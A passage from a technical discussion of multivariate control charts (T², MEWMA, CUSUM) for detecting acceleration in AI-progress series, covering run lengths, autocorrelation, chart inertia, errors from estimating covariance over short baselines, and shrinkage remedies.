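| 0.5 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 31.9 | 129 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

In the running example, a rise of one standard deviation in every series has size 1.17. Interpolating in the table gives a delay of about nine quarters for the multivariate EWMA, compared with 38 for T² and 5.9 for the CUSUM aimed at acceleration. An observer who cares only about acceleration could apply an EWMA to the acceleration score, but would gain little over a CUSUM of the same score. Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between EWMA and CUSUM charts for a single series.

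Average run lengths can hide differences between charts because run lengths are skewed. With an in-control ARL of 200 quarters and independent quarters, half of all T² charts would give a false alarm within 139 quarters. *A Comparison on the MRL Performances of Optimal MEWMA and Optimal MCUSUM* (Khoo, Teh and colleagues, 2011) therefore compares the median run lengths of the two charts when each monitors two series. Both charts were tuned to the same shift and had an in-control median of 370. When tuned to a shift of size 1, the MEWMA chart detected it after a median of 11 observations and the MCUSUM chart after 10. For a shift of size 0.25, the medians were 128 for the MEWMA chart and 139 for the MCUSUM chart.

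MEWMA and CUSUM charts detect changes at such similar speeds that the choice between them can rest on convenience. A MEWMA chart gives a running estimate of how far each series is from trend, in standard deviations, while a CUSUM gives a rough date for the change.

### Neighbouring quarters that resemble each other

All these run lengths assume independent quarters. If each series has an autocorrelation of φ that fades geometrically, the long-run variance of its smoothed residuals is larger than the formula implies by a factor of

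(1 + φ(1 − λ)) / (1 − φ(1 − λ))

For φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 2.6. The charted value then averages 7.9 in control instead of 3, and would be above the limit of 10.78 in about one in four quarters if nobody reset the chart. When λ = 1, the factor is 1, so T² does not have this particular problem.

Wittenberg, Mendler and colleagues (2024), in *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring*, warn engineers who monitor bridges about the same problem. Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, tested a MEWMA chart on hourly readings from six strain sensors on a bridge in Hamburg. They set its limits by resampling whole days of data, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring hours. The resulting limits were between 125 and 176, but would have been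 below 23 if the readings had been independent and normally distributed.

Twelve quarters contain only three whole years to resample, so this method is of little use for AI series. The observer can instead multiply the covariance matrix of zₜ by the factor above for several plausible values of φ and check whether an alarm remains.

### Inertia

Because a multivariate EWMA chart averages in earlier quarters, it can be slow to signal a shift in the opposite direction from an earlier one. Suppose a long chip shortage has pulled all three smoothed residuals down to −0.645, which puts the charted value just below its limit of 10.78. A breakthrough then lifts every series to 3.5 standard deviations above trend and keeps it there. Ignoring noise, each smoothed residual becomes −0.23, 0.14, 0.48 and 0.78 in the next four quarters, and the chart signals in the fourth. It would have signaled in the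 second if the smoothed residuals had started at zero. T² would be 16.7 and would signal immediately.

In the first quarter of the breakthrough, the charted value falls from nearly 10.8 to 1.4. Anyone looking only at the chart would think AI progress had returned to normal.

This example is close to the worst case, which is unlikely. In Knoth's figures for three series, the mean delay for a shift of size 1 is 11.2 observations if the smoothed residuals start at zero, and 10.6 if they start wherever an in-control process has left them. From the worst starting point, the delay is 14.2 with the best λ for that case, compared with 52.4 for T². Inertia lengthens the delay proportionally more when the shift is large. For a single series with λ = 0.133, Lucas and Saccucci put the delay for a shift of three standard deviations at 2.6 observations ordinarily and 4.2 in the worst case.

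Vector CUSUMs also build up a total in one direction, which a later change in the opposite direction must first cancel. This is much less of a problem for a one-sided CUSUM, such as the one aimed at acceleration, because its total never drops below zero.

### Running T² alongside

Lowry and colleagues advise running T² alongside a chart with memory because of inertia. Reynolds and Stoumbos found no explicit evaluation of how quickly such a pair detects shifts, so they ran simulations with four series, one observation an hour and an average of 800 hours between false alarms. A MEWMA chart with λ = 0.026 took an average of 3.0 hours to detect a very large shift, of size 5, and adding T² cut this to 0.7 hours. With λ = 0.12, adding T² cut the delay from 1.6 hours to 0.7. The pair with the smaller λ detected small shifts almost as fast as MEWMA alone and large shifts almost as fast as T² alone.

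T² also helps detect changes that do not last. Most published run lengths assume that a shift continues until the chart detects it, but an exceptional model may lift a series for only one quarter. If the smoothed residuals start at zero and the chart uses the long-run covariance with λ = 0.1, one quarter contributes only 19% of its T² to the charted value. The residuals (1.5, 1.5, −1.5), whose T² of 15.34 raises an alarm, give a MEWMA value of only 2.9.

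Running a MEWMA chart alongside a T² chart increases the rate of false alarms. If each chart has an in-control ARL of 200 quarters and their false alarms rarely coincide, the pair has an in-control ARL of little more than 100 quarters, or about one false alarm every 25 years instead of every 50. The chance of a false alarm in the first five years rises from about one in ten to nearly one in five.

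Setting each chart to an ARL of 400 solves this, as it did for the CUSUM and T². The T² limit is again 14.3, and the MEWMA limit for λ = 0.1 is between 12 and 13. The charts then detect shifts more slowly. In Lucas and Saccucci's tables for one series, doubling the in-control ARL from 500 to 1,000 raises the shortest possible delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.2 to 11.7 observations.

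Another option is to keep the MEWMA limit almost unchanged and use the second chart only for extreme values. Lucas and Saccucci suggest limits of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations for individual observations. For three series, four standard deviations corresponds to a T² limit of about 22, which an in-control process exceeds about once in 16,000 quarters. But that limit would miss the quarter with a T² of 15.34, so a limit of 14.3 is more useful to an observer who wants to know when models and computing power diverge.

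Reynolds and Stoumbos preferred to pair MEWMA with a second smoothed chart, of the squared residuals, rather than with T². The second chart detects large shifts nearly as well as T² does and is much better at detecting small and moderate increases in variance. Detecting those increases is useful in a factory, where greater variability means worse products, but in AI series it may only mean noisier benchmarks, so the plain T² chart seems preferable.

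### Jumps and changes of slope

Knoth's run lengths, like most others, assume that the residuals jump once and stay there, whereas a steeper trend would make them grow steadily. The table shows the quarter in which each chart would raise an alarm if all three residuals grew at the same rate. It extends the earlier noise-free comparison of T² and the aimed CUSUM to other growth rates and adds the vector CUSUM and MEWMA. The MEWMA chart uses λ = 0.1 and the long-run covariance, and the baseline stays fixed.

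| Growth per quarter, in standard deviations | T² | Vector CUSUM | MEWMA | CUSUM aimed at acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31st | 15th | 14th | 12th |
| 0.25 | 13th | 9th | 8th | 7th |
| 0.5 | 7th | 6th | 5th | 4th |
| 1 | 4th | 4th | 4th | 3rd |

Memory matters much less here than in the tables for jumps. A growing residual eventually becomes large enough for T² to detect from a single quarter's data, while the smoothed residual lags behind. If each residual grows by 0.25 per quarter, it reaches 2.0 in the eighth quarter, but its smoothed value is only 0.72.

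The ECI's record scores have a standard deviation of 1.16 points around their trend line, so growth of 0.25 standard deviations per quarter means the trend has steepened from 14 points a year to about 15. Growth of one standard deviation per quarter means a trend of nearly 19 points a year, which all four charts would detect within a year. This detection estimate is optimistic because it treats the baseline's slope and covariance matrix as exactly known.

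### Which chart to use

The right chart depends on the size, duration and direction of the change the observer expects. Size also depends on direction. For example, a rise of 1.5 standard deviations in all three series has size 1.8, but residuals of (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) have size 3.9.

| Size of shift | Duration | Direction | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 or more | Any, even one quarter | Any | T² |
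| Below about 2.5 | A year or more | Unknown | MEWMA or vector CUSUM |
| Below about 2.5 | A year or more | All series up | CUSUM aimed at acceleration |
| Growing each quarter | Lasting | All series up | CUSUM aimed at acceleration |
| Growing each quarter | Lasting | Unknown | MEWMA, with T² if growth may be fast |
| About 1 | One or two quarters | Any | None is reliable; T² has about a 2% chance each quarter |
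| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | MEWMA and T² together, each set to an ARL of 400 |

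## Why covariance estimated from a short series causes false alarms

The run lengths given so far assume that the observer knows the covariance matrix. In practice the observer estimates it, perhaps from 12 quarters of data, and T² is then too large on average. With the known-matrix limit of 12.84, T² for three in-control series will exceed the limit in about 7.5% of quarters instead of 0.5%. Fitting a trend line raises the rate to 13.5%. A correct limit brings the average false alarm rate back to 0.5%, but it makes the chart much less sensitive, and any one observer's rate still depends heavily on chance.

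### Dividing by a variance that is too small

For one series, T² is the squared residual divided by the estimated variance. Suppose the true variance is 1, and half of all possible baselines give an estimate of 0.5 while the other half give 1.5. The estimates are right on average, but dividing by 0.5 doubles T², while dividing by 1.5 reduces it by only a third. The average T² is therefore 1.33 times what it would be with the true variance.

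With several series, there are many more variances to misestimate, because every weighted combination of the series has its own. In 12 quarters, some combination will by chance have varied much less than it normally does. Inverting the estimated covariance matrix gives that combination the most weight.

The change of axes that turns the ellipsoid into a sphere makes the true variance 1 in every direction. A fairly typical set of 12 quarters might then have sample variances of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 along its own three axes. These average 1, but their inverses, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.6, average 1.4. A new quarter 2.5 true standard deviations out along the first axis should have a T² of 6.25, but the observer calculates 15.6 and gets an alarm. The same distance along the third axis gives only 3.7.

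The two errors don't cancel, and at the limit of 12.84 this chart has a false alarm rate of about 4%. It is too strict along the first axis, so ordinary quarters now raise alarms. It is also too lenient along the third, but that prevents few false alarms, because hardly any in-control quarter would have gone far enough along that axis to raise one anyway.

This can also be understood as overfitting. A regression of the benchmark residual on the other two, fitted to 12 quarters, fits some of the noise as well as the real relationship, so the leftover variance averages 0.45 instead of the true 0.55. The benchmark then seems further from its predicted value than it is.

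For normally distributed data, the average exaggeration has an exact formula. If Σ is the true covariance matrix and S is the estimate from m quarters of p series,

E[S⁻¹] = Σ⁻¹ (m − 1) / (m − p − 2)

where E means the average over all possible baselines. For 12 quarters and three series the factor is 11/7, or 1.57. It is 2.75 for six series and 11 for nine. With ten series the formula divides by zero, because the average is infinite.

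With 12 quarters of baseline data, S has no inverse if there are 12 or more series. The 12 quarters supply only 11 independent deviations from the mean, so some combination of the series has zero variance over the baseline, and T² would have to divide by that variance. Fitting a trend line leaves only 10 independent deviations, so 11 series are then enough to cause the same failure. Adding benchmarks to make up for a short history therefore makes the problem worse.

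### False alarm rates with the chi-squared limit

The F distribution used to set the limit of 34.6 also gives the true false alarm rate at any other limit. The table uses the chi-squared limit for a nominal rate of 0.5%, which is 12.84 for three series and 18.55 for six. The columns with a trend apply to the first quarter after the baseline.

| Baseline quarters | Average exaggeration, three series | False alarm rate, three series | Three series with a fitted trend | Six series |
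|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 | 7.5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20 | 1.27 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 11% |
| 30 | 1.16 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 1.09 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

These rates don't depend on the example's correlation of 0.6. *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated* (Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon, 2005) showed that the chart's performance can be worked out without knowing the true means and covariances, because the change of axes removes them from the problem.

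With six series and 12 quarters of data, the chart raises a false alarm in almost a third of quarters, and in 46% of quarters if a trend is also fitted. A chart of AI progress built this way would soon raise a false alarm. Even with 100 quarters, or 25 years, of data, the false-alarm rate is well above nominal.

Nearly all of the excess false alarms come from estimating the covariance matrix. If the observer knew the matrix and estimated only the three means from 12 quarters, the false-alarm rate would be 0.8%. Dividing every T² by 1.57 would remove the average exaggeration, but the rate would still be 2.5%, because some baselines exaggerate T² far more than the average one does.

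Treating estimates as exact is a common mistake. According to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, manufacturing decisions often treat uncertain measurement information as fixed. This may do little harm in a factory that collects hundreds of observations. *On constructing T-2 control charts for on-line process monitoring* (1999) recommends how many baseline samples a chart needs before the chi-squared limit performs about as well as it would with the true parameters.

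### Error in the trend line

Regression theory measures the error of an extended trend line with the leverage of the date being predicted:

h = 1/m + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t is the new date, t̄ is the average baseline date, and the sum runs over the baseline quarters. (This h is unrelated to the CUSUM's limit.) The new residual contains its own noise, with variance 1 after standardising, and the error of the line, with variance h. With ν = m − 2 for the two parameters of the line,

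T²/(1 + h) follows νp/(ν − p + 1) times F(p, ν − p + 1)

For the quarter after a 12-quarter baseline, h is 0.38. If the covariance matrix were known, this error in the line alone would raise the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. Estimating the matrix alone would raise it to 7.3%, and the two errors together produce the 13.5% in the table.

If the observer leaves the baseline fixed and the limit at 12.84, the false alarm rate rises each quarter. It is 19% in the fourth quarter after the baseline, 30% in the eighth and 42% in the twelfth. The exact limits for those quarters are about 62, 85 and 116.

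An error in the fitted slope produces the same residuals as an acceleration, so no statistic calculated from the residuals alone can tell the two apart. With a 12-quarter baseline, the standard error of the slope is 0.084 standard deviations per quarter. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM aimed at acceleration raises an alarm in the twelfth quarter if all three series pull away from their trends by 0.1 standard deviations per quarter. In about one baseline in 12, the fitted lines are shallow enough to make the acceleration score climb at least that fast with no change in AI.

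Ahmadi Yazdi, Zeinal Hamadani and Amiri (2019), in *Phase II monitoring of multivariate simple linear profiles with estimated parameters*, studied three charts for processes in which each sample produces several fitted lines, such as instrument calibration. They found that estimating the parameters strongly affected all three charts, which needed many baseline samples to perform about as they would with known parameters. A factory can take new samples and fit new lines whenever it needs to. AI has only one history, so an observer has only one set of lines, and an error in them affects every later quarter.

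### What the exact limit corrects

The F limit already allows for errors in the means and covariance matrix estimated from a short baseline, so a short baseline doesn't always cause too many false alarms. With a limit of 34.6, or about 50 after fitting a trend, the false alarm rate for the next quarter is exactly 0.5%, averaged over all the baselines the observer might have had.

The average run length is then longer than the nominal 200 quarters. Chen, Yang and Yao (2016) proved this in *On the T2 control chart with estimated parameters*, after simulations had suggested it for years. Their proof starts from the fact that every quarter's T² uses the same estimates. If the baseline understates the scatter, all later values of T² are too high, so false alarms cluster on the observers with such baselines.

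Suppose half of all baselines give a false alarm rate of 0.9% per quarter and the other half give 0.1%. The ARL is 111 quarters for the first half and 1,000 for the second, so the average ARL is 556 quarters. If every baseline had the average rate of 0.5%, the ARL would be 200 quarters.

Once the baseline is fixed, the later quarters are independent and each has the same false alarm rate q, so the probability of getting through k quarters without a false alarm is (1 − q)ᵏ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of (1 − q)ᵏ over all baselines is at least the kth power of the average of 1 − q, because the kth power curves upwards. Adding up these averages over all k gives the ARL, which therefore exceeds 1 divided by the average false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for samples of several observations, but this argument also holds for one observation per quarter.

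The same inequality implies that an observer using the exact F limit is slightly less likely to get a false alarm in the first five years than one who knows the true parameters. The main drawback of the F limit is therefore lower sensitivity. The table shows the chance of an alarm in the first quarter after a shift of two standard deviations in each series, using the running example's correlations and averaging over baselines.

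| What the observer knows | Limit | All three series up | Two up, one down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and covariance matrix | 12.84 | 18% | 97% |
| Only 12 baseline quarters, no trend | 34.6 | 6% | 57% |
| Only 12 baseline quarters, with a fitted trend | 49.6 | 4% | 38% |

With known parameters, the divergence in the last column is almost certain to raise an alarm at once. When the parameters are estimated from a realistic baseline, the chart is more likely than not to miss the divergence in the first quarter. For the shared rise, the chance of detection drops to eight times the false alarm rate.

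### The luck of the baseline

An observer has only one baseline, so an average over all possible baselines is of limited use. The conditional false alarm rate and conditional ARL are the false alarm rate and mean run length for a particular baseline. The observer cannot calculate either without knowing the true parameters.

A single series is enough to show how much they vary. The table assumes that the observer knows the mean and has estimated the standard deviation with 11 degrees of freedom, as 12 quarters would allow. The limits are either ±2.81 estimated standard deviations, which would be correct if the true standard deviation were known, or ±3.50, which is exact when it is estimated.

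| Estimated standard deviation (true value 1) | False alarm rate at ±2.81 | ARL at ±2.81, in quarters | False alarm rate at ±3.50 | ARL at ±3.50, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (one baseline in 20 is lower) | 7.0% | 14 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 0.97 (the median) | 0.65% | 154 | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| 1.34 (one baseline in 20 is higher) | 0.017% | 5,800 | 0.0003% | 340,000 |
| Average over all baselines | 1.7% | 6,800 | 0.5% | Infinite |

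Of two observers who follow the same procedure correctly, one could therefore get a false alarm every three and a half years and the other every 1,400 years. The exact limit lowers the higher rate, but about one observer in 20 still has a false alarm rate nearly five times the nominal one. The chart with a false alarm every 1,400 years is effectively useless, because its limits are 4.7 true standard deviations from the centre and any plausible change of trend would take a long time to reach them.

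In the bottom row, the average false alarm rate at ±2.81 is more than three times too high, yet the ARL is 34 times too long. Both figures are correct. A few baselines greatly overstate the scatter, and their enormous ARLs dominate the mean. At ±3.50 they make the mean infinite. The ARL for a baseline that overstates the variance by a factor v grows roughly like e^(Lv/2), where L is the limit for T², while the probability of such a baseline shrinks roughly like e^(−(m−1)v/2). At ±3.50, L is 12.2 and m − 1 is 11, so the ARL grows faster than the probability shrinks.

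With three series, a baseline has to overstate the scatter in all three directions at once, so the threshold is 3 × 11 = 33. The exact limit of 34.6 is also above this threshold, so the theorem about longer ARLs holds for the running example, but in an extreme and not very useful way.

This makes the ARL a poor target for setting limits when the baseline is short. Chen and colleagues recommend lowering the F limit until the ARL returns to 200. In their example with one series and 50 baseline samples of five observations each, the limit for T² drops only slightly, from 8.22 to 7.87. In the single-series case above, lowering the limits until the ARL is 200 would put them at about ±2.35. The false alarm rate would then average 3.9% a quarter, nearly eight times the nominal rate, yet the mean ARL would still be 200 because a few baselines have enormous ARLs.

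*Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for EWMA charts that monitor a variance. With fewer than about 50 baseline samples, run lengths are so heavy-tailed that the overall ARL is a misleading basis for setting the limits of a chart that detects increases in variance. On those charts, a smaller baseline made early false alarms more likely, even though some runs were extremely long.

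### Charts with memory

In a T² chart, a baseline error acts as one more source of noise in each quarter. CUSUM and EWMA charts are more vulnerable because combining successive quarters cancels independent noise but not an error in the baseline mean, which is the same every quarter.

For a MEWMA chart with a smoothing constant λ of 0.1, smoothing reduces the noise variance of each standardised series to 1/19, or 0.053. The variance of a mean estimated from 12 quarters is 1/12, or 0.083, so the baseline error is larger than the noise left after smoothing. If nobody resets the chart, the long-run average of the charted value is the sum of these two variances multiplied by 19, by 3 for the number of series, and by the exaggeration of 1.57. That average is 12.2, compared with 3 for known parameters and a control limit of 10.78. An in-control process would be above the limit much of the time,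 even without a fitted trend.

A smaller λ makes this worse because it reduces the noise in the smoothed values but not the error in the baseline mean. At λ = 0.1, the baseline would need 1,900 observations before the error in the mean added less than 1% to the charted value, and at λ = 0.05 it would need 3,900. This helps explain the main result of *The Performance of the MEWMA Control Chart when Parameters are Estimated* (Mahmoud and Maravelakis, 2010). Its simulations showed that charts with smaller smoothing constants need larger baselines, and that in some settings the chart needs more than 2,500 samples, or 625 years of quarterly data, to perform as designed.

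*Accounting for phase I sampling variability* (Saleh and Mahmoud, 2017) examines how the MEWMA chart's conditional average run length varies from one baseline to another. In some cases almost all of the run lengths fell below the intended value, so nearly every user would get more false alarms than planned. Larger baselines reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The number of series matters as much here as it does for T². *On the Efficient Monitoring of Multivariate Processes with Unknown Parameters* simulated a relative of the MEWMA chart with limits meant to give an in-control ARL of 200. With a baseline of 20 samples of three observations each, the actual ARL was 91 for two series, 66 for three, 48 for four and 9 for ten. With 500 baseline samples, the ARL for three series was still only 185. Even the smallest of these baselines has 60 observations, so it supplies far more information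 than 12 quarters do.

Charts that use only the direction of each observation, and ignore its size, also give too many false alarms when the baseline is small. In *Effect of Phase I Sample Size on the Performance*, Dovoedo and Chakraborti studied an EWMA chart of this kind with a target ARL of 200. With small baselines, they found ARLs of 107 for two series and 91 for three. They then raised the limits to restore the target, which lengthened delays most for small shifts, where charts with memory have the greatest advantage. In one comparison, the mean delay in detecting a small shift rose from 66 observations with known parameters to 94 with a small baseline, while the delay for a larger shift rose only from 9.0 to 10.1.

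CUSUM charts have the same weakness. A CUSUM of the acceleration score with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 3.49 has an in-control ARL of 200 quarters when the mean and scatter are known. If the observer knows the scatter but estimates the mean from 12 quarters, the standard error of that mean is 0.29. An estimate that is too low by this amount makes every later score 0.29 too high, and the ARL falls to 47 quarters. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the ARL rises to about 1,240. Nearly a third of baselines have larger errors than these.

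When a trend is fitted, the standard error for the next quarter is 0.62, which is more than the allowance. If the fitted line is too low by one standard error, the CUSUM climbs without any change in AI and signals after about 16 quarters on average. It would signal even sooner if the slope were also too low, because the error would then grow each quarter.

Estimating the parameters also changes how charts with memory compare with one another, so the choice between them matters more than it would if the parameters were known. Mahmoud and Maravelakis (2013), in *The performance of multivariate CUSUM control charts with estimated parameters*, found that Crosier's vector CUSUM and the otherwise similar MC1 chart both perform significantly worse if users keep the limits for known parameters, and recommended MC1 when the baseline is small. For single series, *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control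 Charts* found that CUSUM and EWMA charts have similar in-control performance when the parameters are known, but not when they are estimated.

Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimation can make false alarms substantially more frequent while also making the chart less sensitive to real changes. Both effects can occur because some users' baselines understate the scatter, which causes false alarms, while others' overstate it, which causes missed changes. An error in the estimated mean can cause both problems for the same user, because it brings the chart closer to one limit and further from the other.

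The amount of data needed depends on the guarantee the user wants. Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019), in *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, set a single-series chart with λ = 0.1 to an in-control ARL of 500 and estimated its parameters from 30 samples of five observations each. One such baseline in 20 gave an ARL of 50 or less. To be 90% or 95% sure of reaching the nominal ARL without adjusting the limits, a user would need more than 10,000 samples.

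Earlier researchers had set lower data requirements and disagreed about which charts need the most data. Diko and colleagues agree with Jones and colleagues that a small λ requires a larger baseline, whereas Saleh and colleagues had concluded the opposite from the standard deviation of the conditional ARL. The standard deviation is probably the worse guide, because it also increases when a baseline gives an ARL of several thousand instead of 500, which causes no extra false alarms. The extra false alarms come from baselines that give a low ARL, such as 50.

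## How to estimate covariance and set limits from few observations

Twelve quarters are too few to estimate a covariance matrix accurately, so every remedy either widens the limits to allow for the error or uses an assumption in place of the missing data. The simplest remedies change only the limits, while the later ones change the matrix and therefore need new limits too.

### Simulating the limit

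The exact limits for T² (34.6 for the running example, or 49.6 with a fitted trend) apply only to the ordinary covariance matrix and to one quarter at a time. For most other charts there is no formula, but simulation works for all of them. Cabana and Lillo, in *Robust Multivariate Control Chart based on Shrinkage for Individual Observations*, describe the procedure for a new observation. With a trend added, the steps for the running example are:

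1. Draw 12 quarters of three independent standard normal numbers.
2. Fit a line to each series and calculate the covariance matrix of the residuals, dividing by 10.
3. Draw a thirteenth quarter, subtract the values predicted by the lines, and calculate T².
4. Repeat this 200,000 times and find the value that 0.5% of the results exceed.

If the program is correct, its answer should be close to 49.6. The observer can then replace any step, for example by drawing autocorrelated quarters or estimating the covariance matrix differently.

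The simulated numbers can be independent even though the real series have correlations of 0.6, because linear transformations don't change T². Variyath and Vattathoor (2013) rely on the same property in *Robust Control Charts for Monitoring Process Mean of Phase-I Multivariate Individual Observations*. They used 200,000 simulated samples, while Cabana and Lillo used 10,000. With 10,000 samples, a limit for a false alarm rate of 0.5% depends on the 50 largest values, so the true rate could easily be 14% higher or lower than intended. With 200,000, that error falls to about 3%.

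For a CUSUM or MEWMA chart, the third step continues quarter by quarter until the chart signals, and the observer adjusts the limit until the run lengths are acceptable. The average run length is a poor target when the baseline is short. A better target is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first five years, which is equivalent to a false alarm rate of 0.5% per quarter when the parameters are known.

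Wang, Huwang and Yu (2015), in *Multivariate control charts based on the James–Stein estimator*, simulated limits for five series and a baseline of 25 observations, with an in-control ARL of 200. The T² limit was 24.4, compared with 16.75 when the parameters are known. The MEWMA limit, with λ = 0.2, was 26.5. With known parameters the MEWMA limit is lower than the T² limit, but here it was higher because smoothing doesn't remove the error in the baseline means.

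Even with these wider limits, charts with memory still detected shifts faster than T². For a small shift shared equally by the five series, the mean delay was 137 observations for T², 54 for MEWMA and 35 for the MC1 version of the vector CUSUM. With known parameters, a vector CUSUM would need about 20.

### Limits that hold for most baselines

A limit that is right on average still gives some observers far too many false alarms. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* describes a stricter criterion, in which the user chooses a minimum acceptable in-control ARL and the fraction of possible baselines that may produce a lower one.

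In the running example, the observer simulates a baseline, tests perhaps 100,000 new in-control quarters against it, and records the T² value that 0.5% of them exceed. That value is the correct limit for that baseline. The observer repeats this for several thousand baselines and picks a limit high enough for 90% of them.

For a single series with a known mean, no simulation is necessary. One baseline in ten gives an estimated standard deviation below 0.71 times the true value. Limits at ±2.81/0.71, or ±3.94 estimated standard deviations, therefore keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.5% for nine baselines in ten. The exact limits, ±3.50, achieve a 0.5% rate only on average across baselines.

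This guarantee makes the chart much less sensitive. With a typical baseline, the chart has only a 3% chance of catching a jump of two standard deviations in any given quarter, compared with 21% when the standard deviation is known. An observer of AI can choose a looser target. With limits of ±3.15, nine observers in ten will have a false alarm rate of at most 2.5% a quarter, or one every ten years, and the chance of catching the jump rises to 15%. That seems a better choice for a chart whose alarms only prompt somebody to check the data.

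*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) extends the idea to processes whose distribution is unknown. The bootstrap treats the estimated distribution as the true one, draws new baselines from it, and measures the error in the limits computed from those baselines. The paper argues that such a guarantee is usually more relevant than an average, because people run a chart for some time without re-estimating its parameters. Saleh also recommends a bootstrap procedure for EWMA charts, since collecting enough baseline data may be impractical. In separate work on charts for a single mean, Saleh and Mahmoud found that no realistic baseline is large enough to give confidence that the ARL is close to its target.

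The nonparametric bootstrap assumes no particular distribution and resamples the baseline observations. With 12 quarters, a resample contains fewer than eight different quarters on average, and never one more extreme than those already seen. Twelve points give almost no information about an event with a probability of 0.5%, so the observer has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually the normal, and draw samples from that.

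### Fewer series and simpler matrices

The covariance matrix of p series has p(p + 1)/2 parameters, which is six for the three series in the running example. The table shows how much the observer gains by estimating fewer parameters. The limits apply to the first quarter after a 12-quarter baseline with a fitted trend, and are set for a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The last two columns give the chance of an alarm in that quarter after shifts of two standard deviations. As before, the calculations are illustrative and assume true correlations of 0.6.

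| What the observer charts | Covariance parameters | Limit | All three series up | Benchmark and horizon up, compute down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three series, full matrix | 6 | 49.6 | 4% | 38% |
| Three series, one variance and one correlation | 2 | about 25.5 | 8% | 65% |
| Benchmark and compute only | 3 | 31.0 | 6% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 1 | 17.7 | 12% | 1% |

In this example, dropping the time horizon does not make the T² chart worse at detecting a divergence, even one that involves the horizon. Some of the evidence is lost, but the control limit falls enough to compensate. Since the time horizon is also the least precisely measured of the three series, an observer with three years of data could reasonably leave it out of the chart.

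Monitoring the average of the three residuals requires estimating only the variance of that average, because its observed variance already includes the effect of the correlations. With equal weights, the CUSUM aimed at acceleration therefore doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, which is a reason to prefer it when the baseline is short.

The second row keeps all three series but assumes that they have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation. T² then splits into a shared part and a disagreement part, each divided by its own estimated variance. The disagreement part covers two directions, and pooling them gives its variance estimate 20 degrees of freedom instead of 10. The ordinary T² is inflated when the estimated variance is much too small in some arbitrary direction, and these assumptions prevent that.

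Equal variances are hard to justify for three series in different units, unless the observer knows their relative scatter from another source. A more realistic compromise is to estimate each variance separately and average the three correlations. This leaves four parameters. The limit has to come from simulation and should be somewhere between 25.5 and 49.6. Averaging reduces the standard error of the correlation from about 0.20 to 0.16. The reduction in parameters is larger with more series. Ten series have 55 variances and covariances, but only 11 parameters if all the correlations are equal.

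If the correlations differ, their average can be wrong for every pair. Suppose the benchmark index and the time horizon have a correlation of 0.8, while chip sales have a correlation of only 0.2 with each. The average is 0.4, which implies a variance of 1.2 for the gap between any two series. The true variance of the gap between the benchmark index and chip sales is 1.6, so the chart will exaggerate ordinary gaps between them. For the benchmark index and the time horizon it is only 0.4, so the chart will miss unusual gaps.

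*Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) goes further and estimates only the variances. It found this very effective for checking a baseline when there are few observations relative to the number of variables. But with three strongly correlated series, ignoring the correlations loses too much information. T² would be the same for (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5, −1.5), and the reason for using a joint chart was to tell those two quarters apart.

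### Shrinkage

Shrinkage lets the observer adopt a simple matrix only partly:

S* = (1 − a)S + aT

Here T is a simple target matrix (no longer the square root of T²) and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The result is the ordinary estimate when a is 0 and the target when a is 1. PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart*, part of a guide to statistics software, suggests a target whose covariances are zero and whose variances are at or near the median of the estimated variances. It explains that shrinkage lowers the estimated variances in the directions where they are largest and raises them where they are smallest. This counteracts the distortion caused by a small sample. Shrinkage also makes the matrix invertible when there are more series than observations.

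To show the effect with two series, suppose the benchmark residual is 1.5, the compute residual is −1.5, both variances are 1 and the true correlation is 0.6. The correct T² is then 11.25. With 12 quarters of data, roughly one baseline in eight gives an estimated correlation above 0.8, and roughly one in eight gives an estimate below 0.3. The last two columns of the table use a = 0.5.

| Estimated correlation | T² without shrinkage | T² with target correlation 0 | T² with target correlation 0.5 |
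|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.6 | 11.25 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

When the estimated correlation is 0.8, the inverse matrix has 2.78 on its diagonal and −2.22 off it, compared with true values of 1.56 and −0.94. Shrinking the estimate halfway towards 0.5 changes the estimated entries to 1.73 and −1.13. It also reduces the factor by which T² can differ between these baselines for the same pair of residuals from 3.5 to 1.7.

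A target correlation of zero makes T² even more stable, but at about half its correct value, so the chart gives too little weight to disagreement between the series. For AI trends, which probably move together, a moderate positive correlation is a more sensible target. The observer should choose the target before seeing the baseline and give a reason, because the choice affects the result.

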